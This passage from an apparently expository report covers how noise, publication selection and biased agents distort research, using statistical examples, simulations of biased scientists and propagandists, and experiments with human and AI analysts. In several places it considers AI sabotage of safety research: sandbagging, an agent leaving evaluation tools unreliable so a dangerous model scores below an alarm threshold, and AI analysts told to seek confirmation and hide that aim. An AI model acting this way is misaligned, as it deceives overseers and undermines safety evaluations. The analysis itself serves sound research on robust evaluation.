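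The two simulations apply to different questions. Loken and Gelman's selection applies when a researcher has a significant noisy result and wants to know what cleaner measurements of the same people would have shown. The cleaner result would more often be smaller than larger. Schimmack's selection applies when someone compares the published work of careful and careless laboratories, and it shows about equal exaggeration in both. In *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (Replication Index, 2023), Schimmack also fixed the reliability at exactly 80% in every sample and found that noise usually weakened the estimate even under Loken and Gelman's selection. But fixing the reliability removes some of the chance variation that lets noisy estimates come out high.

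Schimmack did find that noise exaggerates raw effects, such as a difference between two averages. Noise in the outcome increases the scatter without shrinking the raw difference, so a result must be larger to reach significance. When both measures gave significant results, the noisy one gave the larger effect 90% of the time. Neither side disputes that selection inflates the results of small studies, or that researchers should not assume the true effect is larger than a significant estimate.

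### Undoing selection

The most direct remedy is to analyse all the results, not just the significant ones, as Gelman (2017) recommends. Researchers would then have to write up the dull studies, which make up 83% of the total in the lying example.

If the dull studies are lost, readers can shrink the published estimates towards zero. Van Zwet and Cator give the formula for a simple case in which true effects in the field scatter around zero with standard deviation τ and the study has standard error s:

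corrected estimate = published estimate × τ²/(τ² + s²)

With τ and s both 2 points, a published reduction of 5 points becomes 2.5, close to the true reduction. But if the researchers wrongly assume that effects in their field are typically around 6 points, the multiplier is 0.9 and the estimate drops only to 4.5, still above the developers' line. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) warns that badly chosen assumptions can leave the exaggeration in place or make it worse.

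A new replication also avoids the bias, provided that researchers report it whatever the result, but one replication is seldom enough. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimated that findings that only just reach the 5% significance level would reach it again, with the same sample size, between 10% and 25% of the time in experimental economics, psychology and social science. Even in experimental economics, which did best, only about one finding in six had at least an 80% chance of replicating.

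### Noise in a measured cause

Noise can also create a bias even when researchers keep every result. Suppose AI models lie less when they suspect they are being tested, and each extra point on a ten-point suspicion scale lowers the lying rate by 2 percentage points. Researchers measure suspicion in many models, with some random error, and fit a straight line relating the lying rate to measured suspicion.

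The slope of that line is the covariance between measured suspicion and lying, divided by the variance of measured suspicion. Random error does not change the covariance on average, because it is unrelated to lying, but it adds to the variance. As *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* sets out, the result is

observed slope = true slope × true variance/(true variance + error variance)

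If the true variance and the error variance are both 4, the multiplier is 0.5 and the observed slope is 1 point instead of 2. Studying more models makes the researchers more certain of the wrong slope. The multiplier has the same form as the one that corrects for selection, but here it introduces the bias in the slope.

Real measurements can be less reliable than this. *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* (Rutter, Millard and colleagues, 2023) compared repeated measurements from UK Biobank, a health study of half a million adults. The reliability was 0.29 for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, so a simple analysis would find only 29% of the protein's true association with an outcome.

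Random error in measuring a single cause weakens its observed relation to the outcome but does not create a relation where none exists. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers studies of diet and disease, notes that the usual significance test remains valid and only loses power. This no longer holds when researchers also adjust for other variables that they measure badly, because the adjustment removes only part of those variables' influence.

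Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, showed this by adding random error to the records of 7,395 patients with vascular disease. Noise in systolic blood pressure weakened its apparent link to heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. When they adjusted for the ankle-brachial index, which compares blood pressure in the ankle and the arm, noise in that index made the link look stronger. In a separate analysis that adjusted for diastolic blood pressure, noise in the diastolic readings made the link look weaker. Undirected noise can therefore bias a result in either direction, and studies that share a design and a measurement problem will tend to share the bias.

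Researchers can correct simple dilution by dividing the observed slope by the reliability. For C-reactive protein, this means multiplying by about 3.5, which also widens the margin of error. They need repeated measurements to know the reliability, and UK Biobank invited about 20,000 people back for a second visit. If the other variables are noisy, researchers need to know the errors in those too. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* warns that this may require repeated measurements or more laborious methods in a large subsample.

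They can also average several readings. Four readings per model would reduce the error variance in the example from 4 to 1, raising the reliability to 0.8 and the observed slope to 1.6. Extra readings are easier to get from AI models than from patients, but averaging reduces only the error that varies between readings.

### When finding no danger counts as safe

Suppose a developer will raise an alarm if a model completes a dangerous task in at least 50% of attempts. The model's true success rate is 60%. Its tools crash at random and spoil a quarter of the attempts, and the scoring script counts those as failures. The measured rate is 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%, so the developer raises no alarm.

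The crashes are unrelated to how well the model was doing, but they can only turn successes into failures, so every crash that changes the score lowers it. The verdict is wrong once crashes spoil more than one attempt in six. With 100 attempts, luck would still lift the score to 50% or above about 18% of the time. With 1,000, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time. An AI agent that wanted models to look safe could leave the tools unreliable, without working out which way each fault moved the result.

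Even balanced noise can favour a finding of safety if the developer demands strong evidence of danger. Suppose the tools work, but the developer raises an alarm only if the score is significantly above 50%, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when the true rate is exactly 50%. The developer will then detect danger less often with smaller tests. A model with a true rate of 60% will trigger the alarm 99% of the time in a test of 400 attempts, 62% of the time in a test of 100 and only 15% of the time in a test of 25.

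Failing to find an effect is often weak evidence that there is none. For findings in experimental economics that only just reach significance, Vu and Faridani put the chance that the true effect is close to zero at 16% before any replication. A successful replication lowers this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because these replications are often too small to detect real effects.

Drug trials have a similar problem when a company wants to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. These "non-inferiority" trials succeed if they show that the difference between the drugs is smaller than an agreed margin. Carelessness usually hurts a company trying to prove a benefit because it hides the difference between the groups, but for the same reason it can help a company running a non-inferiority trial. Suppose the old drug cures 80% of patients, the new one cures 65%, and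 the margin is 10 points. If half the patients in each group never take their tablets and recover at the same rate in both groups, the difference shrinks from 15 points to 7.5. The new drug would then pass a large enough trial, even though the true difference exceeds the margin.

Non-inferiority trials put the burden of proof on the company. The whole confidence interval must lie within the margin, so a small trial will usually fail. An AI developer could likewise have to show that the success rate is significantly below 50%. If the tools work, a model with a true rate of 60% would then pass a test of 100 attempts only about once in ten thousand tries. But if crashes spoil a quarter of the attempts, the same model will pass 24% of the time with 100 attempts and 93% with 1,000.

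The developer can discard the crashed attempts and run more. Getting 100 valid attempts would take about 133, a modest increase. This is fair only if crashes are unrelated to success. If longer attempts are both more likely to succeed and more likely to crash, discarding the crashes still makes the model look safer than it is. A more cautious developer would count the crashes first as failures and then as successes, which gives a range from 45% to 70%, and would not clear the model while that range includes 50%. Running the test on another model known to succeed 60% of the time would also help, since a score of 45% would expose the fault, but this requires a suitable model and roughly doubles the testing.

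### Errors in a chain

Averaging works for separate studies of the same question, but many conclusions depend on a series of steps that must all be right. A safety assessment may assume that the model performed as well as it could, that the task resembled the real danger and that the script scored the answers correctly. If a conclusion depends on ten such steps, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty steps it is about 36%. A second error seldom corrects the first, and a single bad step can remove the support for the whole conclusion, whereas one bad study among ten shifts their average by only a tenth of its error.

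Later studies can also inherit an early error. Suppose one team measures a baseline lying rate with a random error of 3 points, and a hundred later studies compare their results with that baseline. If the later studies have independent errors of 5 points, averaging reduces those errors to 0.5 points but does not reduce the baseline error. The pooled estimate then has a typical error of √(3² + 0.5²), or about 3.04 points.

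An error can change direction when a later study inherits it, so that an exaggerated benefit in one trial makes the next trial likely to miss a real one. In an example from *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), an early trial of a drug reports a hazard ratio of 0.65, which means that patients on the drug suffer the outcome at 65% of the usual rate. Researchers use this figure to plan a larger trial and decide that 500 patients will be enough. The true ratio is 0.92, so the second trial finds no significant benefit, and the drug appears to have failed. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to 1/(ln HR)², where HR is the hazard ratio, so the second trial needed about 27 times as many patients, or more than 13,000.

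Byrnes, writing in the newsletter *Sensible Medicine*, supports a call to actively correct errors that build on earlier ones, because the scientific record cannot be relied on to correct itself. He doubts that such errors are always innocent. For example, researchers may knowingly collect two small samples instead of one large one to improve their chances of finding a large effect.

If an independent check at each step catches four errors in five, the chance of an error at each step falls from 5% to 1%, and a ten-step chain holds 90% of the time. This takes ten extra checks, and an error found late may mean redoing every step after it, so the early steps are worth checking first. Averaging ten independent measurements of the shared baseline would reduce its typical error from 3 points to just under 1.

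### Noise as delay

Even when noise cancels, researchers need more data to average it out. If the variance of each study doubles, they need twice as many studies for the same precision.

In the earlier filter example, 400 studies each had an error of 0.10, and the margin was 0.04. Suppose the researchers complete ten studies a week, so the program takes 40 weeks. A saboteur adds another independent error of 0.10 to every study, in a random direction, which doubles the variance. The researchers now need 800 studies to recover their original precision, which takes an extra 40 weeks. If they stop at 400 anyway, the standard error rises from 0.005 to 0.007, but the sabotage will almost never change the decision because the margin is still more than five standard errors wide.

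Anthropic estimated that sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time for an experiment. If collecting data took up all the time, a fourfold delay would correspond to four times the variance, or random errors twice as large.

Researchers can still reach wrong conclusions if they do not wait for the extra data that noise makes necessary. If a deadline arrives before those data do, and the rule treats the absence of an alarm as safety, the added noise favours release. If researchers publish only significant results, the added noise also makes those results exaggerate the effect more. In the lying example with a standard error of 2 points, doubling the variance raises the average size of a published result from 5 points to 6.9.

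Researchers can collect more data or reduce the noise in each study. Gelman generally prefers reducing the noise when research is very noisy, because a larger sample reduces the variance but not any bias in the design. Suppose the added error in the sabotaged filter program comes from an unreliable measurement that researchers can repeat independently. Taking four readings in each study would cut the added variance to a quarter, making 500 studies as precise as 800 with one reading each. This saves money if each extra reading costs less than a fifth as much as a single-reading study.

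## Simulated research communities with biased members

Philosophers of science use simulations to study how biased members affect a research community, because nobody can rerun the history of a science without those members. The modeller decides what is true, gives each simulated scientist a rule for doing experiments and learning from the results, adds a source of bias, and counts how often the community reaches the truth. In most of these models the scientists are honest, and the bias comes from what they publish, who funds them, or who passes on their results.

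### Pooling many replications

In *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct*, Romero (2016) simulated communities that repeat an experiment many times and pool the results. He varied the available resources, the experimenters' biases and the publication norms. The same statistical methods could lead the communities to the true effect or away from it, depending on these social conditions.

In an extension of Romero's simulation, each experiment compares two groups whose true difference is either 0.41 standard deviations, a typical effect in behavioural research, or zero. A well-funded experiment has 156 people in each group and a poorly funded one has 36. Researchers publish either everything or only statistically significant results. Researchers with a "direction bias" also suppress every result below zero. The pooled estimate averages 25 published experiments.

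| True effect (36 people per group) | What researchers publish | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | everything | about 0.41 |
| 0.41 | significant results | about 0.65 |
| 0 | significant results in either direction | about 0 |
| 0 | significant results above zero | about 0.55 |

When the true effect is zero and only significant results are published, a result from a small experiment must be at least 0.47 in size to appear, so every published study is off by at least that much. The pooled estimate is still right because the errors in the two directions cancel out. If researchers also hide the negative results, the estimate rises to 0.55. Hiding the negative results without requiring significance would produce an estimate of only about 0.19, so the two filters together bias the estimate much more than either does alone.

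This result depends on a very large file drawer. If there is no true effect, only one experiment in forty is both significant and positive, so 25 published experiments imply about a thousand conducted. The result also depends on strict filtering. If researchers published even a fifth of the positive results that fell short of significance, the estimate would drop from 0.55 to about 0.25. The result doesn't depend on how well the scientists reason, because they make no inferences in this model.

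The extension also tests whether Bayesian statistics would help. A Bayes factor measures how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another does. The simulated Bayesians publish when the factor favours either hypothesis by at least three to one, so they publish strong evidence against an effect as well as for one. With small experiments and a true effect of 0.41, their pooled estimate is close to the truth, but it rises to about 0.5 if they suppress negative results. If they suppress negative results when there is no true effect, they find only a weak positive effect.

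If researchers publish inconclusive results, the two methods do equally well, and neither corrects a direction bias when there is no true effect. The Bayesian advantage therefore comes from changing which results researchers leave unpublished. It would disappear if a company withheld a trial showing that its drug did nothing, however strong the evidence.

Bruner and Holman (2018) replied to Romero in *Self-Correction in Science*, arguing that science can correct itself if scientists seek the truth and keep developing better ways to combine data. The published version (2019) compares several pooling techniques in the presence of publication bias. Such techniques require a correct account of which results are missing. Suppose an analyst corrects the pooled estimate of 0.55 for suppressed non-significant results but does not know that researchers also hid negative results. The corrected estimate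 would be about 0.19, which is much better than 0.55 but still not zero.

### One member who never learns

Pooling treats the community as a list of results. Other models include the scientists' beliefs, which determine the experiments they do next. Most are based on one that the philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted from economics. Scientists choose between two treatments, A and B, without knowing which is better. In each round, every scientist tries the treatment she prefers on a number of patients and shares the results with her neighbours in a network. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

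Even an honest community can settle on the wrong treatment. If B is better but its early results are poor by chance, everyone may switch to A, and then nobody collects the data that would show the mistake. Zollman found that sparse networks can do better than dense ones, because some scientists don't hear about the unlucky results and keep testing B. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that this advantage holds under narrower conditions than it first seemed. Zollman (2025) now concludes that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

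Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, added to this model one member whose results tend to favour the worse treatment and who never changes its mind. They concluded that such an agent prevents the community from ever converging to the truth. An honest scientist's unlucky streak ends and later data outweigh it, but the biased agent keeps producing results with the same slant for as long as the others listen.

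One remedy is to let the scientists choose whom to trust by ignoring results that would be very unlikely if their own beliefs were right. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner point out in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) that this works better when studies are large. Suppose a scientist correctly believes that B succeeds 55% of the time. An honest study of 10 patients will find four or fewer successes about 26% of the time, so a biased report of four successes looks normal. A biased report of 450 successes in 1,000 patients would be more than six standard deviations below what she expects.

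A milder bias is harder to spot in any one study. If the biased agent reports 50% successes in studies of 100 patients, each report is only one standard deviation too low. Forty such reports pooled are more than six standard deviations too low, so keeping a record for each source helps reveal the bias.

The remedy depends on scientists starting with roughly correct beliefs. A scientist who wrongly believes that B succeeds 45% of the time would find the biased agent credible and her honest colleagues suspicious. Weatherall and O'Connor found in separate work that some apparently reasonable rules for discounting unreliable sources can split a community into permanently opposed camps. Connecting scientists to more colleagues is the simpler protection, and Weatherall and colleagues report that Holman and Bruner found dense networks best when a biased agent is present. This is the opposite of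 Zollman's early finding about honest communities.

### Funding that corrupts nobody

The biased agent in that model produces slanted data. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses a second model to show that a company can slant a field whose members all remain honest. Its motivating example is heart drugs that companies tested in the 1980s by measuring whether irregular heartbeats stopped. Some researchers sincerely favoured this quick test before any company paid them, but the drugs turned out to increase the risk of death.

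The simulated field has 20 scientists who compare a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 45% of the time with the drug and 50% of the time without it. Each scientist has a slightly different way of measuring success, which makes the drug look better or worse than it is by a random amount. At the start, these methods do not lean collectively for or against the drug. Each scientist runs between 50 and 100 trials per round. Each round has a 2% chance that one scientist leaves, and the replacement learns a method from someone already in the field, most likely from someone who runs many trials.

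The company pays for 20 or 100 extra trials per round for every scientist whose method makes the drug look at least 3 percentage points better than it is. It doesn't influence anyone's method or beliefs. The extra trials make these scientists' results count for more and also bring them more students.

If the methods vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 27% of scientists would qualify for the company's money. If each gets 100 extra trials, they would train about 47% of newcomers, and the next generation would start with more methods that favour the drug. With 20 extra trials each, they would train about 32%.

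In the simulations, the company's funding made the field less likely to reach the right conclusion, and larger grants did more damage. When every scientist used the same method, the funding had no effect because the company could not favour one method over another. Wide variation in methods did some harm even without a company, because an unfavourable draw could spread through training.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funder. When it supported everyone who ran at least 75 trials per round, the field became less reliable. Half of the scientists without company funding met that standard, compared with 90% of the company's favourites, who had 20 extra trials from the company. When the funder ignored trials that the company had paid for, the field became more reliable.

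*Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) mainly objects to simulating a company that knows each scientist's slant in advance, which no real company could. In its own model, the company learns by trial and error. Each of the 100 scientists has a fixed chance of reaching the correct conclusion in a study, and these chances average 55%. The company becomes more likely to fund scientists who give it the answer it wants and less likely to fund the others. It also makes half its choices at random, because otherwise it commits too early to scientists who happened to give it the answer it wanted once.

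The company still succeeded, and more easily when the scientists were more diverse. If their chances of being right have a standard deviation of 2 points, fewer than one scientist in 100 will be wrong more often than right. With a standard deviation of 10 points, about 31 in 100 will be, which gives the company plenty of people to fund.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest awarding some grants by lottery. In the runs they plot, random funding alone always led every scientist to the correct belief, while company funding alone often prevented agreement on it. When both funders were active, agreement usually came later and sometimes not at all. But the simulated lottery could fund as many scientists as the company could, and a smaller one would presumably do less. A lottery also preserves whatever lean a field already has, and this one worked because the average scientist was right more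 often than wrong.

In both models, the scientists follow simple updating rules, and their beliefs do not depend on who pays them. This idealization strengthens the argument that a field can become biased without corruption. It may also exaggerate the harm, because the scientists treat every result alike. Real researchers might notice that the drug looks good only under one method and ask why.

### Passing on the convenient results

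A company can also mislead the people who rely on research without interfering with the research community. Weatherall and colleagues modelled this as part of the "tobacco strategy", the campaign by cigarette makers to create doubt about the dangers of smoking. Their simulated scientists compare treatment A, which is known to work half the time, with treatment B, which is slightly better. Policy makers do no experiments and start out doubtful about B. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on every genuine result that happens to favour A and none that favours B.

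Weatherall and colleagues varied the number of scientists from 4 to 50, the number of patients per study from 1 to 1,000 and B's success rate from 51% to 70%. In many of these settings, the scientists correctly agreed that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain that A was, even though nobody had falsified or suppressed anything. In terms of Meng's polling identity, the propagandist creates a correlation between a study's result and whether policy makers see it.

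The updating rule shows why small studies help the propagandist. The policy makers consider only two possibilities, for example that B works 55% or 45% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same factor, so the evidence in a study is its successes minus its failures. If B works 55% of the time, a thousand patients will on average produce 550 successes and 450 failures, a score of +100. Dividing the patients into smaller studies doesn't change this average, but it does increase how much evidence the propagandist can pick out.

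| How scientists divide 1,000 patients | Share of studies that favour A | Total score of those studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 studies of 1 patient | 45% | −450 |
| 100 studies of 10 | 26% | −79 |
| 10 studies of 100 | 13% | −8 |
| 1 study of 1,000 | under 0.1% | practically none |

A policy maker who hears from every scientist gets a total of +100 from them, and whatever the propagandist repeats is added to that. With single-patient studies the total is −350, and the policy maker becomes convinced of A. With studies of 10 patients the total is +21, so the propagandist only slows the policy maker down. With one large study the propagandist has nothing to pass on. Someone who pools all the data gets the same answer in every row, so dividing research into small studies does harm only when someone selects among them.

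Most policy makers hear from only some of the scientists. Suppose 20 scientists each test B on 10 patients per round, and a policy maker listens to half of them. Those ten scientists contribute +10 on average, while the propagandist, who draws on all 20, contributes about −16. The policy maker's odds on B therefore fall by about two-thirds each round. The policy maker would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 to move towards the truth.

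A larger research community doesn't necessarily protect the public. If policy makers still listen to only ten scientists, additional scientists mainly give the propagandist more results to choose from. A longer debate can also give the propagandist more results. When the propagandist has the stronger influence, policy makers do better if the scientists agree quickly, even though a quick agreement is more likely to be wrong.

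The propagandist can also run its own experiments and publish only those that favour A, which works best when the studies are as small as possible. Weatherall and colleagues think passing on other people's results is often the better strategy, because it is cheap and nobody can dismiss the research as company science.

In another version of the model, the propagandist is replaced by a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. For studies of 10 patients, the average result that favours B scores about +3.5 and the average result that favours A about −3.0. Together they give the policy maker a net score of +0.5, compared with +2 from two studies chosen at random, so learning is about a quarter as fast. This kind of reporting acts like added noise. In the simulations, it often delayed policy makers but never turned them away from the truth, whereas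 one-sided reporting can reverse the conclusion.

These results depend heavily on the simple way policy makers update their beliefs. The policy makers treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample, and they count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist still misled policy makers but was less effective, particularly with those who heard from many scientists. A policy maker who knew how the propagandist chose its results could discount them further, a possibility Weatherall and colleagues leave to later work.

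### Uninformative work compared with misleading reports

Schöppl's *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* comes closest to comparing random error with directional bias. In its model, scientists exchange separate pieces of evidence about one question, such as whether a patient has lung cancer. Each piece has a fixed true or false value, and the scientists know exactly how the pieces relate to the question and to one another.

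Schöppl simulated 30 scientists in a network where each had two neighbours on average. The evidence consisted of nine pieces, three of which were uninformative on their own. In the baseline, everyone investigated occasionally and shared known evidence at random. Schöppl then gave a quarter of the scientists one of two strategies. "Obfuscating" scientists investigated and discussed the least informative pieces first. "Misleading" scientists had the results from the start and shared only those that happened to point to the wrong answer. Neither group falsified anything. Schöppl averaged 100 runs of 100 steps and measured how far the scientists' beliefs were from the belief that all nine pieces would justify.

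The baseline community started with an average error of about one third and reached the justified belief after 60 to 70 steps. With obfuscating scientists, the error started at about the same level but fell more slowly from around step 10, and a little remained at step 100. Uninformative evidence took up conversations in which scientists could have shared useful evidence. With misleading scientists, the error was roughly double the baseline between steps 10 and 50 and stayed higher throughout. Disagreement among the scientists also started at more than twice the baseline level. These effects appeared even though in about 20% of the runs there was, by chance, no misleading evidence to share.

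Steering people towards useless work caused delay, and steering them towards wrong answers caused more error, as expected. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the misleading scientists have their evidence at once, while the obfuscating ones must look for theirs. The averages also include the strategic scientists' own beliefs, which probably explains some of the early error and disagreement. A cleaner test would give both groups the same amount of evidence and measure only the other scientists' beliefs. The obfuscating strategy also makes the evidence less useful without making any of it wrong, so it isn't strictly random error. Schöppl kept the share of strategic scientists at a quarter, so the model does not show how consistent misleading behaviour must be before it changes a conclusion.

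Both communities in Schöppl's model should eventually recover, because there are only nine pieces of evidence to find. The strategic scientists even help complete the set by sharing misleading pieces. In the treatment models, every round can produce new misleading results, so policy makers may never recover. Real research programs are probably closer to the treatment models when studies are cheap to repeat, and closer to Schöppl's when a few decisive experiments would settle the question. Schöppl describes the model as a best case, since no real scientist knows perfectly how the evidence fits together.

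### Repeating a test or using a different one

A scientist who has one positive result can repeat the same test or try a different one. According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, a second positive result is more convincing if it comes from an independent method. Whether this is true depends on what might be wrong with the test.

Philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann studied tests that are either perfect or useless, where a useless test gives random results unrelated to the truth. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of being perfect, and a useless one gives a positive result 20% of the time. If the hypothesis is true, two positive results from the same test have a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.232. If the hypothesis is false, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.032. The two results multiply the odds on the hypothesis by 7.25, whereas two positive results from different tests of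 this kind multiply them by only about 5.1. Repeating the same test gives stronger evidence here because a useless test would seldom be positive twice, so the agreement suggests that the test works.

Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, considered a more realistic choice, in which a test is either reliable but subject to random error, or biased towards positive results but still somewhat sensitive to the truth. Suppose a reliable test detects a true hypothesis 80% of the time and wrongly supports a false one 5% of the time. A biased test always detects a true hypothesis but also supports a false one half the time, and any given test has a 20% chance of being biased.

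If the hypothesis is true, the probability of two positive results from one test is 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 1², or 0.712. If it is false, the probability is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.5², or 0.052. The two results therefore multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by about 14. With two different tests, the probabilities are 0.84² if it is true and 0.14² if it is false, which multiplies the odds by 36. Someone who started at even odds would be 93% confident after repeating the test and 97% confident after using a different one.

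More generally, repetition is better only if a biased test has a lower ratio of false positives to true positives than a reliable one. Osimani and Landes explain in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that this condition doesn't depend on how likely bias is. For the reliable test in the example, the ratio is 0.05/0.80, or 0.0625. If the biased test always detects a true hypothesis, its false positive rate would have to be below 6.25% for repetition to be better, and above the reliable test's 5% for it to count as biased. At 6%, repeating the test multiplies the odds by 262 and switching to a different one multiplies them by 261, so the advantage of repetition is negligible.

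Osimani and Landes found that varied evidence fails to help in fewer cases than earlier models implied, and that it helps in most realistic cases, where biased tests are very biased. In their model, results can also look too good to be true. A reliable test in the example would miss a fifth of true effects, so ten positive results in a row would raise the probability that the test is biased from 20% to about 70%.

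Repetition can therefore expose a test that gives random answers, since its results will soon disagree, but a biased test can keep giving consistent results. These calculations assume ideal Bayesian reasoners who know the error rates of both kinds of test. They also treat the faults of different tests as independent, which is wrong if the tests share a mistaken assumption.

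## Experiments on how analysts' leanings and selective checking change results

Bias can enter research before publication, when an analyst decides whether the code is right, which variables to use and which result to report. Three recent experiments tested how much analysts' expectations and beliefs affect these decisions, one with job applicants as the analysts and two with AI agents.

### Looking harder at surprising results

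Selective checking means looking harder for mistakes when a result is unwelcome or unexpected. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested for it in a coding exercise that the World Bank gave to applicants for research posts in 2024 and 2025. The sample was 1,036 applicants who agreed to share their answers.

The applicants analysed an invented trial of a teaching programme in 480 schools across two states. Beforehand, they read the results of six real trials of similar programmes, which had all raised test scores by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. More than 87% then predicted an effect in that range.

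The accompanying notes explained that a score of 99 meant a pupil's result was missing, but the code was a trap for anyone who forgot to remove the 99s. This mistake made the programme appear to raise scores by 0.15 standard deviations in one state and lower them by 0.16 in the other. The correct answer was about zero in both. About half the applicants, chosen at random, analysed the state with the surprising result first, and the rest analysed it second. All applicants could revise their answers before submitting, so the order gave nobody an advantage in hiring, but Ferman and Finamor used only the initial answers.

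Ferman and Finamor's main analysis covers 788 applicants who had already shown that they could run a regression. Nearly all of them failed to notice the missing scores when they got their first result. The share who did notice was 7.8% among those who saw the expected result first and 8.8% among those who saw the surprising result first. They had registered this comparison in advance, and the one-percentage-point difference is well within the range of chance.

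Ferman and Finamor later realised that the second question offered another comparison. About 2% of applicants first noticed the problem on that question when its result was surprising, compared with 0.5% when its result was expected. Both groups had by then seen two contradictory results, so the contradiction should not explain the difference, unless a fall after a rise looks more suspicious than a rise after a fall. Combining the two comparisons, they estimate that a surprising result raised detection by 1.4 percentage points, or 18% of the 7.8% baseline. With a standard error of 0.7 points, the estimate just misses significance at the usual 5% level on a two-sided test but reaches it on the one-sided test they had planned. The evidence for selective checking is therefore suggestive but thin. Better coders noticed the problem more often, but there was no evidence that they were less selective.

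### From balanced mistakes to a lean

Coding errors are common even in leading journals, so it matters which ones survive. Suppose they start out equally likely to push a result up or down, and researchers expect an increase. The researchers catch a share e of the errors that push results up and a larger share u of the errors that push them down. Among the errors that remain, the share pushing up is

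p = (1 − e)/[(1 − e) + (1 − u)]

Nobody made more upward errors than downward ones, but the researchers corrected more of the downward ones. If every caught error is fully corrected, errors of size s shift the pooled estimate by s(u − e)/2. The table shows this shift for the filter example, in which 400 studies each start with an error of 0.10 and a shift of 0.04 changes the decision.

| Expected errors caught | Surprising errors caught | Errors that remain | p among them | Shift in the pooled estimate |
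|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | 9.2% | 92% | 0.504 | 0.0007 |
| 50% | 59% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.0045 |
| 80% | 94% | 13% | 0.77 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The first row uses Ferman and Finamor's rates. The errors stay almost perfectly balanced because most people missed errors in both directions. The next two rows keep the 18% advantage but assume more careful researchers. In the third row, most of the remaining errors point the same way, but so few remain that the estimate hardly moves. Selective checking alone would change the decision only if researchers' catch rate were 80 percentage points higher for surprising errors than for expected ones.

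Real researchers may check their results more selectively than these applicants, who had no stake in whether the programme worked. Ferman and Finamor suspect that people also check results they want less carefully, though their experiment did not test this. They are particularly concerned about placebo tests, in which researchers look for an effect where there should be none. If a coding error hides an effect in such a test, researchers get the result they hoped for and may not look further. Similarly, an error that makes a model pass a safety test may go unnoticed if everyone expected it to pass.

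If half the researchers in a field expected the programme to raise scores and half expected it to lower them, the effects of their selective checking would roughly cancel out across studies. But researchers who read the same literature tend to expect the same thing, as the applicants did after reading about six trials. An early mistake in that literature could then make researchers less likely to notice later mistakes that agree with it.

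### Human teams with the same data

Two analysts can also reach different answers without either making a coding error, as many-analyst projects usually find. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

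In a larger project, 158 researchers in 71 teams ran 1,253 statistical models to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the results in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. The estimated change in support for welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point averaged +0.014 for teams that favoured immigration, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for teams that opposed it.

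The difference between the two committed groups was therefore 0.033. It grew to 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, mostly because of the adjustment for discipline. Five choices in setting up the analysis accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Other researchers in the project had scored each team's methods without knowing whose they were, and gave lower scores to both committed groups than to the moderates.

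Researchers dispute whether the gap is real. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis of bias. When they corrected it, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that there was no coding error and stand by their conclusions. Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, something else about the teams could explain the gap, because the researchers chose their own politics. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using AI agents, whose beliefs can be assigned at random.

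### AI analysts with five sets of instructions

Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the referee data and two other datasets. One came from a trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The other came from American election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news have more consistent political views. The agents ran on two of Anthropic's Claude models and two Qwen models. Bertran and colleagues fixed in advance the quantity to estimate, and each agent cleaned the data, chose a method and stated whether the results supported the hypothesis.

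They also gave each agent one of five personas:

- A neutral persona received only the instruction to be rigorous.
- A negative persona suspected that the hypothesis was false.
- A positive persona was already convinced that it was true.
- A confirmation-seeking persona had to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence in favour.
- A strong confirmation-seeking persona had to do the same at any cost and leave this aim out of its report.

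Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models the agents ran on, then audited the full transcript of every run for serious faults, such as invented results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs with each of the first three personas, 53% of the confirmation-seeking runs and 57% of the strongly confirmation-seeking runs.

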